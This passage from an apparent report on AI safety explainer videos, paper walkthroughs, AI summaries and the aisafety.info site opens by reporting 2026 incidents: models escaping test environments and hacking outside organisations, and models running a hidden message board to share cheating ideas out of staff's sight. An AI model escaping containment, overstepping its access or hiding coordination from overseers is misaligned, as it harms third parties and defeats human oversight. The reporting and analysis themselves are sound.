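Another old worry was that a capable system might escape the environment its makers built to contain it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that this had happened. During a test of how well its models could exploit vulnerable software, the models hacked the systems around the test, escaped and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Booth (2026) wrote in the TIME article *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that observers considered it the first real-world case of loss of control. The breach was serious but did limited damage. Hugging Face had reported it to the police before learning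 that OpenAI's models were responsible.

Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three in which its models had hacked outside organisations. None of the organisations had noticed. The headline of ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) adds that the models did so "on their own", and the article gives some conditions that a video would need to keep. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company running the tests, Claude did have access, and it treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise. Older models carried on after finding evidence that they had reached the open internet, while the newest one stopped.

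Models have also deceived people and cheated outside purpose-built scenarios. During cybersecurity tests in spring 2026, OpenAI's models set up a secret message board where they swapped ideas for cheating, and staff did not notice for weeks, according to The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026). That August, Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents took unauthorised actions online during a UK evaluation.

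These incidents make the older videos look more accurate about what might happen than about why. Anthropic said it saw no evidence in its three cases that a model was pursuing a goal of its own, and that the models were doing what the test asked. The cheating on OpenAI's tests looks like specification gaming. Neither set of incidents required a machine that wanted to survive. A teacher who shows the stop button video today should probably mention these incidents and explain that a system can get out of control while trying to do its assigned task.

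### Correcting a published video

A website's editors can fix a wrong sentence in minutes, but YouTube does not let creators replace a published video with a new file at the same address. Creators can cut out a passage, mute or blur part of it, and change the title, thumbnail, description and captions. They can also list corrections in the description or a pinned comment. To change what the presenter says, they have to upload a new video, which starts with no views or comments, and existing links won't lead to it.

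Creators can therefore remove a false statement from a published video but can't add missing information. Spartz could cut the line about "totally neutral" prompts, but would have to use the description or a pinned comment to tell viewers that the models had only two options. Many viewers never read either. AI in Context has the same problem with the caveats missing from its AI 2027 film.

The title is the easiest part of a video to correct. 80,000 Hours could change a title for accuracy as quickly as it already changes titles to attract viewers. For older videos, makers could add a dated note at the top of the description listing which claims no longer hold and what has happened since. This would be especially useful for videos that teachers assign, because students can't easily tell that a video's account of "today's" models is three years old.

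Even a quick correction won't reach people who have already watched the video, or change the copies that others have made. For instance, the blog post with Spartz's full narration will still include the claim that the prompts were neutral, whatever changes Spartz makes to the video.

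## Paper-walkthrough channels and keeping up with research

Paper-walkthrough channels try to help people who already know the basic arguments keep up with new research. A presenter takes one paper, or several from the same week, and explains what the researchers claim, how they tested it, what the main figures show and, in the better videos, where the result might not hold.

### Types of walkthrough

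Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher, makes long videos that read papers critically, showing the paper on screen, reading parts aloud, drawing on the figures and stopping to question claims. Kilcher's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model (Part 2)* (2025) is the second of two videos, released four weeks apart, on one Anthropic paper about the internal workings of its model Claude. At this pace, viewers can see how the researchers got from a figure to a claim and where an experienced reader becomes suspicious.

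Emmanuel Ameisen of Anthropic discussed the same paper in a podcast interview, TWIML AI's *Exploring the “Biology” of LLMs with Circuit Tracing with Emmanuel Ameisen*. As an insider, he can explain why the team chose its methods, but he has less reason than Kilcher to dwell on their weaknesses.

Two Minute Papers, which has 1.8 million subscribers, makes short videos on the highlights of research papers, though they now often run well over two minutes. Its presenter, the computer graphics researcher Károly Zsolnai-Fehér, explains the main idea with analogies and a lot of enthusiasm.

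Neel Nanda, who researches interpretability at Google DeepMind, reads papers from that field, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Nanda goes through a paper with three of the people who wrote it. They had found 26 components that the language model GPT-2 Small uses to identify who receives something in a sentence. For example, given "John and Mary went to the shops, and John gave a bottle of milk to", the model should predict "Mary".

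Nanda can supply background that a general presenter would lack, but is also closer to the work. In *A Walkthrough of In-Context Learning and Induction Heads*, Nanda discloses having worked on the paper. That video stops partway through the paper, and Nanda's *A Walkthrough of Toy Models of Superposition* mostly covers the high-level ideas, so even an expert's walkthrough may leave out much of the detail. Nanda urges other researchers to make such videos, saying the "effort to usefulness ratio is way better than writing papers".

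AI Explained covers new models more than individual papers. Its host, Philip, calls the channel "hype-free" in the *AI Explained Official Podcast* listing, though one recent title is "OpenAI Security: Controlling Models is Now 'Hell'". Companies publish long reports with their models, including safety test results, and few people have time to read them. In June 2026, AI Explained made a "Full 319 page Breakdown" of the report for Claude Fable 5. This is useful, but the company that wrote the report chose which tests to describe.

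AI Explained was still releasing videos in November 2026, and Two Minute Papers was active until at least June. The newest video in an index of Kilcher's uploads dates from July 2025. Nanda's walkthroughs cover papers from 2021 and 2022, so they are better for learning the foundations of interpretability than for following new research.

### A safety paper and its walkthrough

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) investigated why chatbots sometimes stop behaving like helpful assistants and start encouraging a user's delusions or talking like mystics. They told three openly available models to play 275 characters, including a consultant, a jester and a ghost. They recorded the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it writes, and subtracted the average for the characters from the average for ordinary assistant replies. The result is a direction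 called the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along it indicates how assistant-like the model is at that moment.

The researchers next had other AI models play users in thousands of conversations. The three models stayed within their normal range when they helped with coding and writing, but drifted out of it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

To limit this drift, the researchers used a method called activation capping, which changes the activations by this rule:

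h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activations, v is the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along the axis and τ is the lowest position allowed. If v has length 1 and τ is 5, the rule leaves a position of 7 unchanged and raises a position of 3 to 5 by adding 2v to h. Capping cut harmful replies to jailbreak prompts by nearly 60% in the two models where the researchers tested it, without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability.

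Two Minute Papers covered this work in a ten-minute video, *Anthropic Found Out Why AIs Go Insane*, released on 12 February 2026. It had 248,133 views when a summary site recorded the count. Three sets of online notes, one made from the video's captions, agree closely on its content.

The presenter's best analogy describes capping well, comparing it to lane-keep assist in a car, which lets people steer freely and nudges them back only when they are about to leave the lane. Capping limits how far the model's personality can move, so in the example above, a model could jump from 9 to 5 in a single reply without triggering it. But all three sets of notes also wrongly describe capping as a limit on how fast the personality can change.

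Some of the findings are also different in the notes. According to them, drift is more common in writing and philosophy than in coding, but Lu and colleagues found that writing conversations stayed within the normal range and therapy-like ones did not. The presenter mentions emotional users separately, and some writing requests, such as demands for a particular author's voice, did push the models away from the assistant persona. Even so, a viewer could think that a chatbot is likely to go wrong while editing an essay.

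The presenter also suggests that drift may explain why a chatbot's answers get worse when someone keeps asking the same coding question, and recommends opening a new chat. The paper gives little support for this explanation. Coding conversations stayed within the normal range, and the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position. A new chat may well help for other reasons. For instance, models can do worse with very long inputs, the subject of Kilcher's July 2025 video.

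One discrepancy probably came from Anthropic. The presenter says the reduction in jailbreaks was about half, rather than nearly 60%. Anthropic's blog post about the research also gives "roughly 50%", and the description of *Anthropic Found Out Why AIs Go Insane* links to that post as "the paper".

The boldest addition is the claim that the researchers "have discovered a universal grammar for AI personality", which a study of three models cannot establish. The main axis was very similar in all three, with correlations above 0.92, but other differences between characters were organised less consistently.

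None of the notes mentions the limitations that Lu and colleagues list. They tested no frontier models, used simulated users and thought it "likely flawed" to assume that the assistant persona corresponds to a single direction. The video's title makes these omissions worse by suggesting that Anthropic has explained why AIs in general go wrong. The models tested came from Google, Alibaba and Meta.

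There is no sign that the presenter challenged anything in the paper, though a longer critical reading could have. For example, the link between a model's position on the axis and its harmful replies was only moderate (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). Models playing an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant persona, yet the demon gave more harmful replies, so the kind of character matters as well as its distance from the assistant.

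### Which papers get a video

Most papers never get a walkthrough. In October 2026, researchers submitted a record 42,152 papers, about 1,360 a day, to arXiv, a site for sharing work before peer review. They did so despite a new limit of two papers a month for each submitter, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports 9,869 submissions in September 2016 and 20,569 in September 2024.

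ArXiv also covers subjects such as physics and mathematics, but if only one paper in a hundred were relevant to AI safety, that would still be more than 400 in October. A partial list of Two Minute Papers' uploads has 13 videos for the first 53 days of 2026, or fewer than two a week. Only the video about the Assistant Axis has a title clearly about safety.

Popularity affects the choice of papers, since YouTube rewards watch time and a realistic simulation of fire is more fun to watch than a table of results. At least six of those 13 videos are about simulation or graphics, which is also the presenter's field.

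Novelty matters too, because it is easier to write a title for a first discovery than for a repeat of an old experiment. If another team found that capping did not work on a frontier model, that would matter more to most users than the original result, but a video titled "A Method From February Works Less Well Than We Thought" would attract far fewer clicks. People who follow research through highlights will therefore hear about many discoveries but few of the later failures.

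AI companies also make their own papers easier to cover. Four of the 13 titles mention a company, and none mentions a university. Anthropic's post on the Assistant Axis has charts, sample conversations and a link to a demonstration, so a presenter can prepare much of a video from it. The post has no section on limitations, which may be why the video seems to leave them out. Nanda also favors company papers, but for a different reason. Three of the four papers in these interpretability walkthroughs came from Anthropic, where Nanda used to work.

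Reading lists can cover many more papers than videos can. In *LLM Research Papers* (2026), the machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka lists papers he bookmarked from January to May, and he warns readers not to treat the list as complete. A list like this still reflects one person's interests, and readers have to do more of the work themselves.

### AI-generated summaries, podcasts and videos

AI tools avoid part of the selection problem because they can summarize any paper within minutes. Google's NotebookLM answers questions about documents a user uploads and can also turn them into a narrated video or a podcast with two artificial hosts. The podcasts first appeared in September 2024, according to *AI-generated podcasts* (2025). NotebookLM uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers from passages fetched from chosen documents. The aisafety.info chatbot uses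 the same general method.

A model that is given a source document may still write things the document doesn't support. Dutta, Dhamecha and Shivaswamy (2026), in *On Improving Faithfulness of Podcasts from Documents*, had five language models write podcast scripts from 1,500 documents. One of the five, GPT-4o, also scored each speaker's turn from 1 (not supported by the document at all) to 5 (fully supported). GPT-4o's own scripts had the highest average, 3.89. This could reflect bias towards its own output, although a model from Alibaba's Qwen family also rated GPT-4o's scripts above its own when it was the judge. Across all the models, scripts based on academic papers had the lowest average of the five document types, 3.38.

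The models in this study were old by 2026, so current ones may do better. The scores are also rough, since the judge's ratings correlated only 0.63 with people's. But the study shows how a podcast can cover a paper thoroughly and still mislead. GPT-4o scored 4.81 out of 5 for including the main points, so its scripts tended to add things more than omit them.

Even a true addition can mislead listeners about what a paper says. Dutta and colleagues give the example of a NotebookLM podcast about "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind most language models. The podcast mentioned ChatGPT, which did not exist until 2022. This is helpful background, but a listener who has not read the paper cannot tell which statements came from it. With a safety paper, a listener could mistake a model's guess about the implications for one of the researchers' findings.

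Unsupported claims were also the main problem in *Faithful by Design* (2026), a test of AI summaries of clinical trials. On a scale from 1 (worst) to 3 (best), the summaries averaged 1.55 for avoiding such claims and 2.29 for factual accuracy. One person scored only 51 pairs of outputs, and clinical trials differ from AI research, so these scores are weak evidence of how often a summary of an alignment paper would be wrong.

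Newer tools still make mistakes with quotations. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) compared AI literature reviews against a set of 102 articles and found that NotebookLM had altered seven quotations. The tools invented no references in the reviews or in the five searches included in the results, but one excluded NotebookLM search reported an article that does not exist. It is therefore safer to copy quotations from the paper itself.

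Some evaluations are too weak to detect these errors. *CS-PaperSum* (2025) compared ChatGPT's summaries of computer science papers with the originals by shared keywords and topic similarity, and called the summaries "a reliable tool". These measures can miss a reversed finding, because "capping reduced harmful replies" and "capping increased harmful replies" share almost all their keywords. A useful test has to compare the claims, as Dutta and colleagues did.

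There is less evidence about AI-generated videos. *Verified, not generated* (2026) cites experiments in which people learned roughly as much from them as from human-made or recorded ones. But the researchers controlled the videos' content, whereas a student who generates a video about a new paper usually has nobody to check it. Dutta and colleagues scored only written scripts, so their results don't show how often a generated diagram misrepresents a method.

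Errors can build up in summaries of summaries. The notes on the Assistant Axis video repeat its mistake about the speed limit, and Summify's machine-generated page on the Two Minute Papers video adds new errors by calling the models Qwen and Gemma "Quen" and "Jama".

### What a walkthrough can replace

A walkthrough is good enough for deciding whether to read a paper. Ten minutes of video on the Assistant Axis is enough to learn what the researchers were looking for, roughly how they looked and whether the subject is interesting. An AI summary can do the same for a paper that no presenter has covered, and a mistake at this stage usually does little harm. Anyone who plans to repeat a claim should at least read the abstract and the limitations section. For the Assistant Axis paper, those would have corrected the video's most misleading impressions.

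Checking the result takes much more work. A critical reader like Kilcher can point out that an experiment does not support a conclusion, but cannot tell from the paper alone whether the experiment would work again. Lu and colleagues published their code and the full transcripts of their case studies, so other researchers can inspect the conversations and try capping on newer models. More videos about the paper would not make the 60% figure more certain, since they would all rely on the same experiment.

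## Whether explainer videos produce understanding

Viewers can learn very little from an accurate explainer video. They often finish one believing they understand something they cannot explain or apply, which psychologists call an illusion of understanding. Most experiments on this use physics, medicine or practical skills, but they suggest ways to improve alignment videos and reasons to be wary of comments such as "now I get it".

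### Why pictures help and decoration can hurt

The psychologist Richard Mayer's cognitive theory of multimedia learning makes three assumptions. People take in spoken words and pictures through separate channels. Each channel can hold only a few items at once in working memory, the short-term store people think with. To learn, people have to actively select what matters, organise it and connect it to what they already know.

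Suppose a narrator says that the CoinRun agent ran past the coin while the clip shows it doing so. The viewer hears the words and sees the picture, so the two don't compete. They also arrive together, so the viewer can connect them while both are still in working memory. If the same sentence appears as text on the screen, the viewer has to read it and watch the agent at the same time. The viewer has to remember the clip if the narrator describes it a minute after it ends.

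Mayer (2023), in *Research Based Principles for Designing Multimedia Instruction*, divides a learner's mental work into three kinds. Extraneous processing comes from poor design, essential processing from the difficulty of the material, and generative processing from the effort to make sense of it. All three share a limited capacity, so a red-eyed robot unrelated to the argument leaves the viewer with less capacity to follow it. *Saying the wrong thing* (Muller, Bewes and colleagues, 2008) quotes an earlier passage in which Mayer writes that irrelevant pictures can also bring the wrong background knowledge to mind. The robot may lead a viewer to fit the argument into a film plot about machines that hate people.

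There is good evidence that people learn better from words and pictures than from words alone. The Chartered College of Teaching's *How multimedia can improve learning and instruction* says that this research measured whether people could apply what they had learned to new problems, which is a stricter test than recall. But the design rules for multimedia do not work equally well everywhere. Hendrick reports in *Which Multimedia Strategies Actually Improve Learning?* that a newer meta-analysis found a moderate overall effect, and that in 2024 Mayer asked researchers to specify which learners, lessons and circumstances each principle applies to.

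### Video compared with other teaching

*Video improves learning in higher education* (Noetel, Griffith and colleagues, 2021) combined 105 studies of 7,776 students in total. Replacing other teaching with video improved learning by 0.28 standard deviations, enough to move an average student above about 61% of the comparison group. Adding video to existing teaching improved learning by 0.80 standard deviations. The second figure is less informative about video itself, because students given an extra video usually also spend more time on the subject.

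Results vary a lot around these averages. Sex, Drugs, Economics (2020), an economics blog, quotes an early version of the analysis, which estimated that half of such replacements would help students and 19% might be unhelpful. Behavioral Scientist's *Should Video Lectures Be the New Normal in Higher Ed?* explains that the benefit was moderate when video replaced something like an assigned reading and quite small when it replaced a teacher. Someone learning about alignment on their own usually chooses between a video and an article, so the comparison with reading is more relevant.

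Trenholm and Marmolejo-Ramos (2024), in *When Video Improves Learning in Higher Education*, found that more than 80% of the studies came from health sciences such as medicine and nursing. They argue that these courses mostly teach facts and procedures, so the results apply only to that kind of learning. They inferred this largely from the subjects, without examining every test. They also suggest that video would do harm where students have to reason more abstractly, and cite other research that found mathematics better suited to the classroom than to distance teaching. Their re-analysis can't confirm this, because it included hardly any such courses and the average effects stayed positive. Still, following an argument about a machine's goals is quite different from remembering the steps of a clinical procedure, so 0.28 may be a poor guide to how well video teaches it.

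### Misconceptions that survive a clear explanation

If air resistance is ignored, gravity is the only force on a ball thrown upwards once it leaves the hand. Many physics students believe that the ball also carries a force from the hand, which gradually runs out. Derek Muller, who later founded the YouTube channel Veritasium, wanted to know whether a video should mention such mistakes or just explain the physics well.

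Muller and colleagues randomly assigned first-year students at the University of Sydney to one of four videos on Newton's first two laws and analysed results from 364 students. One video was a concise lecture. Another added interesting details that were not on the test, such as why beginners might learn to juggle with scarves. A third added common misconceptions to the concise lecture and refuted them. In the fourth, a student voiced the same misconceptions and a tutor discussed them with the student.

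Students took the same 26-question test before and after watching. Those who saw the concise lecture gained 1.77 marks on average, compared with 4.41 for the refutation and 4.77 for the dialogue. Both differences from the lecture are large, with effect sizes of 0.79 and 0.83. The extra length does not explain them, because the video with interesting details was nearly two minutes longer than the refutation and produced a gain of only 2.41. Students learned something from the concise lecture, but their median score rose only from 8 to 9 out of 26.

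The students took part unsupervised, wherever and whenever they liked, so they could have looked up answers. They took the second test straight after the video, so the study doesn't show how long the benefit lasts. The researchers excluded nearly half of the 678 participants, for reasons such as not finishing the test or watching more than one video. But the four groups were still about the same size afterwards, so there is no sign that many more students dropped out after one video than another.

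The interesting details did not measurably harm learning, although Mayer's theory predicts that they would. Muller and colleagues suggest that such details may help unsupervised learners pay attention. YouTube viewers are also unsupervised, so a joke or short digression may be worth the working memory it uses.

In alignment, a misconception comparable to the ball's imaginary force is that a machine would resist being switched off only if it feared death. Robert Miles's stamp collector video challenges a similar assumption, that a general AI would think like a person. Muller's results suggest that explainers should state such misconceptions and say why they are wrong, because viewers can fit a correct explanation to the mistaken idea they started with.

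Misconceptions can also come from the video itself. For *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, Kulgemeyer and Wittwer (2022) made two videos of just over two minutes with the same visuals and narrator. One explained force correctly, and the other taught that moving objects store force until it runs out. About half of the 149 trainee primary school teachers in the study watched each video, and most of the trainees knew little physics.

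The two groups were about equally confident that their video was correct and that they had understood it, averaging 1.71 after the correct video and 1.66 after the wrong one on a scale from 1 (most confident) to 5 (least confident). But scores for correct ideas rose from 0.45 to 0.63 out of 1 after the correct video and hardly changed after the wrong one. The wrong video nearly doubled scores for the misconceptions, from 0.34 to 0.65. After accounting for prior beliefs, the choice of video explained 48% of the remaining variation in misconception scores.

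Kulgemeyer and Wittwer expected the wrong video to produce more confidence because it fits everyday experience, but it did not. The result is still bad, since beginners' feeling of having understood was no guide to whether the explanation was true. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer also cite a real German video that suggests cars have "a lot of force". It had nearly 600,000 views, and one commenter called it much better than their teacher. Viewers who heard from Two Minute Papers that activation capping limits how fast a chatbot's personality can change probably felt equally well informed.

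### Watching, reading and overconfidence

Watching someone do something well can make people think they could do it too. Kardas and O'Brien (2018), in *Easier Seen Than Done*, tested this in six experiments with 2,225 people. In the first, 1,003 people learned about pulling a tablecloth from under a set of dishes. Those who saw the trick 20 times rated their chance of success at 3.91 out of 7, compared with 3.12 for those who saw it once, an effect size of 0.50. Giving people more time with written instructions had no clear effect on their confidence.

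Other experiments checked whether the confidence was justified. People who watched a clip of a bull's-eye 20 times predicted they would score about 44 points with one dart, compared with 34 for people who had watched it once. Among people who threw a dart, those who had watched 20 times averaged 21 points and those who had watched once averaged 27, a difference that could be due to chance. In another experiment, 100 people watched a moonwalk, predicted how judges would rate their own attempt, and then tried it. Repeated watching raised their predictions by 0.66 standard deviations but did not improve their dancing.

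These clips showed a skill without teaching it, and people don't watch the same six seconds of an alignment video 20 times. Kardas and O'Brien also think viewers overestimate themselves because they can't see how a movement feels, and an argument has no physical feel. They found that letting people hold juggling pins after watching someone juggle made them less overconfident. For an argument, the nearest equivalent is probably trying to explain it to a friend who disagrees, which soon reveals the steps one can follow but not reproduce.

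Easy reading can have a similar effect. *When science becomes too easy*, by Lisa Scharrer and colleagues at the University of Münster, compared how people responded to articles written for the public and articles written for experts. The study had 73 participants in Germany with a range of educational backgrounds, according to Alex Fradera's summary for the British Psychological Society. After reading the easier articles, people trusted their own judgement more and were less interested in asking someone who knew more, according to Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy*. Nautilus' *A Little Bit of Science Knowledge Is a Dangerous Thing* (2023) describes later research that fits this finding, in which a little scientific knowledge could lead to overconfidence.

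Some of the extra confidence is reasonable, since people understand an easy article better than a technical one. The confidence becomes a problem when the article leaves out whatever makes the question hard. A film about AI risk can do this by omitting the counterarguments, and viewers then cannot tell how much they would need to learn before judging the question themselves.

### Tasks and questions

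Giving viewers a task after a video may correct their overconfidence. *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer, 2025) reports two experiments in which trainee primary school teachers watched a seven-and-a-half-minute video about energy. The first experiment had 244 participants across all its sessions. Half of those who watched the video then spent up to 30 minutes applying what it taught to new cases, such as a car driving uphill.

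The half-hour task lowered their belief that they had understood from 3.60 to 3.30 out of 5, an effect size of 0.69. It did not measurably improve their knowledge. They scored 0.49 out of 1 on a physics test about energy, and people who had only watched the video scored 0.50. The task could still be useful, because someone who knows that they haven't understood a topic has a reason to keep studying it.

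Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer also argue that the task made people's self-assessment more accurate. Confidence and knowledge correlated at 0.36 afterwards in the group with the task and at 0.21 in the group without it, but with about 90 people in each group, that gap could easily be chance. The researchers also changed some of the confidence questions after the task, for instance asking whether the task, rather than the video, had been easy to understand. This could account for part of the drop in confidence.

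The second experiment helps answer that objection. Some of its 175 participants only had to repeat what the video said, while others applied it to new cases. Both groups answered the changed questions, but confidence fell by 0.36 points after the application task and by only 0.17 after the repetition task. Trying to use an idea therefore seems to expose more gaps in understanding than repeating it does.

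The long-term results are harder to interpret. A month later, confidence was related to knowledge in the two groups that had done a task, but not in the group that had only watched the video. But the video-only group had also become the least confident of the three, so any illusion of understanding does not seem to have lasted. Only 17 people in that group took the final test, and the group had known less physics at the start.

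Video makers can also put questions inside a video. *Mind wandering and education* describes an experiment by Szpunar and colleagues that split a 21-minute statistics lecture into four parts. One group took a short test after each part, another reread the same material, and a third did unrelated arithmetic. The researchers interrupted people at random moments to ask whether their minds were wandering. The tested group said yes 19% of the time, compared with about 40% in the other two groups. But each group had only 16 people, and a similar experiment by Jing and colleagues found almost no difference.

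*Interpolated testing and content pretesting as interventions to reduce task-unrelated thoughts* (Welhaf, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger version with 195 students and a statistics lecture of about 50 minutes. Questions reduced mind wandering from 47% to 40%, an effect size of 0.29, but did not improve scores on the final test. The results may differ from those of the earlier studies because those studies let people take notes, and the tested groups usually took more of them, whereas Welhaf and colleagues did not allow notes.

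The lack of a learning benefit is not very surprising. In this study, the correlation between mind wandering and final scores was −0.39. Even if mind wandering caused all of that relationship, an attention effect of 0.29 would raise scores by only about 0.11 standard deviations, which is too small to detect reliably with 195 students. Questions may also help people remember the particular facts they are tested on, but this study provides no evidence that adding a few quiz screens would make a long lecture an effective lesson.

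Krebs and colleagues found a more encouraging result for alignment videos meant to get people reading. In their experiment, described by Kuepper-Tetzel (2024) in *To Prompt or Not To Prompt*, watching an explainer video helped people learn from a text afterwards only if they also got questions to think about. *Do questions interspersed in short online instructional videos improve short- and long-term student recall?* sets out a plan to test questions in a real biology course. The first two of the course's four videos had questions in 2024, and the last two did in 2025, so the researchers can compare two years of students on the same material, including in an exam two months later.

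### Two questions about instrumental convergence

A video on instrumental convergence could end by asking, "What do researchers call the argument that AI systems with very different goals would pursue the same subgoals?" and offering specification gaming, instrumental convergence and goal misgeneralisation as answers. Anyone who remembers the phrase can answer correctly. A correct answer would show that they had paid attention and could probably recognise the term in an article, but they might have no idea why the argument is supposed to work.

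A harder question would describe a case that the video did not mention:

"A library has two machines that shelve books. Machine A makes plans to get as many books as possible onto the right shelves by Friday. Machine B works out where one book goes, shelves it and moves on to the next, without planning further ahead. The librarian is going to switch both off on Wednesday. Which machine has a reason to prevent this? Does your answer change if a faster machine will take over A's work?"

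Machine A has a reason to stay on, because fewer books will be on the right shelves by Friday if it is switched off. If a faster machine will take over, A has a reason to let the librarian switch it off, because more books will then be in place. Machine B has at most a reason to finish shelving the book it is holding. A viewer who came away thinking that AIs want to live will probably say that both machines would resist, or that A would resist even with a replacement. These wrong answers show which misconception the next version of the video needs to address.

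A correct answer would show that the viewer can use the argument and knows one of its limits, but not that they accept it. Someone could get everything right and still doubt that engineers will ever build anything like machine A, or that resisting a librarian leads to taking over the world. Marking that person down would test agreement instead of understanding.

### How well the results apply to AI safety

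None of these experiments used a video about AI. The findings about attention and working memory probably still apply, since viewers shouldn't be able to hold more in working memory just because the subject is AI. It is therefore reasonable for people making AI safety videos to match the pictures to the words and ask viewers to apply an idea. The effect sizes are much less likely to carry over, because they depend on the test, the audience and how much viewers already knew. The trainee teachers also watched as part of a study, whereas many people who watch an alignment video are already interested in the subject or worried about it.

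The results on misconceptions apply only partly to AI safety. Physics has correct answers, and researchers have spent decades documenting students' mistakes. Some questions about alignment also have correct answers. The CoinRun agent either went for the coin or it didn't, and a viewer who thinks the shutdown argument depends on a fear of death has misunderstood it. Informed people disagree, though, about whether AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. Scharrer's participants could have asked an expert, but a viewer who asks several experts this question may get different answers.

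Refutation is risky on such questions. "People will simply switch it off" can be a misunderstanding of the argument or a considered view about how engineers will manage these systems. A video that presents it as a beginner's mistake would probably persuade many viewers, but so would an equally polished video that dismissed worries about AI as science fiction. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer's participants could not tell a true explanation from a false one even in basic physics. When a premise is disputed, video makers should therefore explain who disagrees and why. They should call a claim a misconception only if it gets the argument or an experiment's findings wrong.

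## How the aisafety.info question-and-answer site works

Readers of aisafety.info can choose from hundreds of questions, such as why people couldn't just turn off a misbehaving AI, and read an answer of a few paragraphs. This lets them look up their own doubts, whereas a video maker has to guess which misconceptions viewers hold. Volunteers and paid editors write the answers, and a chatbot called Stampy answers questions that don't have a written answer.

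### From question to published answer

Readers of AISafety.info type a topic into the search box. If no finished answer appears, they can click "I'm asking something else" to see any unfinished drafts on the subject, each with a button that opens it for editing. The site's June 2023 instructions for writers use the example of Cartesian frames, a mathematical way of describing an agent's choices. Other questions came from YouTube comments and from the writers themselves. The team keeps the full list in Coda, an online database, where each question has a status such as "Not started" or "Bulletpoint sketch".

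Every question on AISafety.info has its own Google Doc. The document for the page about the site's scope shows the template, with the answer first, then spaces for alternative phrasings, related questions and rough notes. The related questions become links on the finished page.

One writer takes charge of each answer's document while others comment and suggest changes. The writer can ask for feedback on the project's Discord server and, once confident in the draft, ask a reviewer to check it before it is published. Readers can still comment after publication by clicking the answer's edit button, which opens the document.

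The instructions also let writers start from a language model's draft if they marked it and took responsibility for anything the model had made up. Writers were supposed to do this only if they knew the subject well enough to spot fabrications. This rule is sensible, but it relies on people judging their own knowledge, which the experiments on explainer videos suggest they often do badly.

Before the site's soft launch in 2023, the team ran two "distillation fellowships", in which paid editors spent three months improving old answers and writing new ones. For the second, from July to October 2023, AISafety.info offered at least five full-time remote places at $2,500 a month. Applicants could show their skills at a three-day writing event in June, which had prizes of $100 to $1,000. The organisers considered both what applicants wrote and how much they helped other writers.

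The site had 280 live answers at its soft launch and hundreds more in draft. In 2025 the team reported a total of over 300, so the collection had grown only slowly, although the editors had also rewritten the introduction. Alignment Research Feed, which lists new safety writing, includes an aisafety.info answer dated 26 February 2026 on representation theorems, which show when a utility function can describe an agent's preferences. Answers on the site itself are harder to date. The one on instrumental convergence, for example, has no date, so readers can't tell when the editors last reviewed it.

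### How Stampy writes an answer

Stampy grew out of a $5,000 bounty for a chatbot that could walk people through common bad arguments about alignment. Lemoine, Lemoine and Lee responded with a prototype, which they announced in *Introducing AlignmentSearch*, and the Stampy team built on it. By April 2023 there were at least five such chatbots, according to AISafety.info's slides from that month.

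The site's chatbot, Stampy, is supposed to look first for a human-written answer, but it did not always do so. In AISafety.info's *Stampy chatbot usage recordings*, a team member reviewed recordings of people using the chatbot between June and August 2024. One person typed "What is instrumental convergence?" and got a generated answer, although the site has a page with that title. The reviewer suggested matching typed questions to existing pages, and the site's explanation of the chatbot now describes that behaviour.

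When there is no match, Stampy uses retrieval-augmented generation, as NotebookLM does. Errors can enter at every step.

The team's software first collects the documents. StampyAI's *AI Alignment Research Dataset* lists research papers, selected forum posts, YouTube channels and 17 blogs, including those of OpenAI, DeepMind and Eliezer Yudkowsky. None of the 17 belongs to a prominent sceptic of existential risk, so Stampy will often find sceptics' views only as their opponents describe them. The collection also contains aisafety.info's own answers, so Stampy can repeat an editor's mistake and cite the editor's page, which a reader might take for independent support.

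The software then splits each document into chunks of a fixed size, which can separate a claim from its conditions. For example, Arbital's page on instrumental convergence has a section on "Convergence and its caveats", and splitting such a page could leave the argument in one chunk and the caveats in another.

To find relevant chunks, another model turns each one into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same to the question. The software compares the two lists with a dot product:

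q · c = q₁c₁ + q₂c₂ + … + q₁₅₃₆c₁₅₃₆

Here q is the question and c is a chunk. If each were only two numbers, a question at (0.8, 0.6) would score 0.96 against a chunk at (0.6, 0.8) and 0.6 against a chunk at (0, 1), so the software would rank the first chunk higher. A high score means that the chunk and the question are about similar things, not that the chunk is true or recent. "AI systems resist being shut down" and "AI systems do not resist being shut down" would probably score about the same for the same question, and a question about what AI can do today might bring up a paper from 2022.

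Next, the software puts the best chunks into a prompt, with instructions on how to write the answer and cite the sources. In 2024 a bug at this step included the user's latest question in a summary of the earlier conversation, which led to odd answers. Some began "Based on the sources provided" when there were no sources. The reviewer blamed this bug for nearly all the odd answers in the recordings. In one that the reviewer didn't blame on the bug, the model finished its reply and then made up the user's next question.

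Even with a perfect prompt, the model can also add claims that the chunks don't support, as Dutta and colleagues found with AI-written podcast scripts. Stampy's citations help readers catch this, but a link doesn't guarantee that the source supports the sentence next to it. The site warns people to "always verify" Stampy's sources, which is good advice for researchers, but many newcomers use a chatbot because they can't follow the papers. Users who find a mistake can paste the question, answer and citations into a form for reporting problems with Stampy.

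Most people in the 2024 recordings used the chatbot casually, and many scrolled around briefly and left. Some clicked a suggested question and seemed to read the answer, but fewer went on to a second. A small number asked serious questions of their own, such as why a superintelligent AI wouldn't just change its goal to something easier. The reviewer thought Stampy's replies to these were satisfactory, though one user had to rephrase the question several times to get one. Someone who asked whether AI would kill everyone received only an error message.

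### Informing readers and arguing a case

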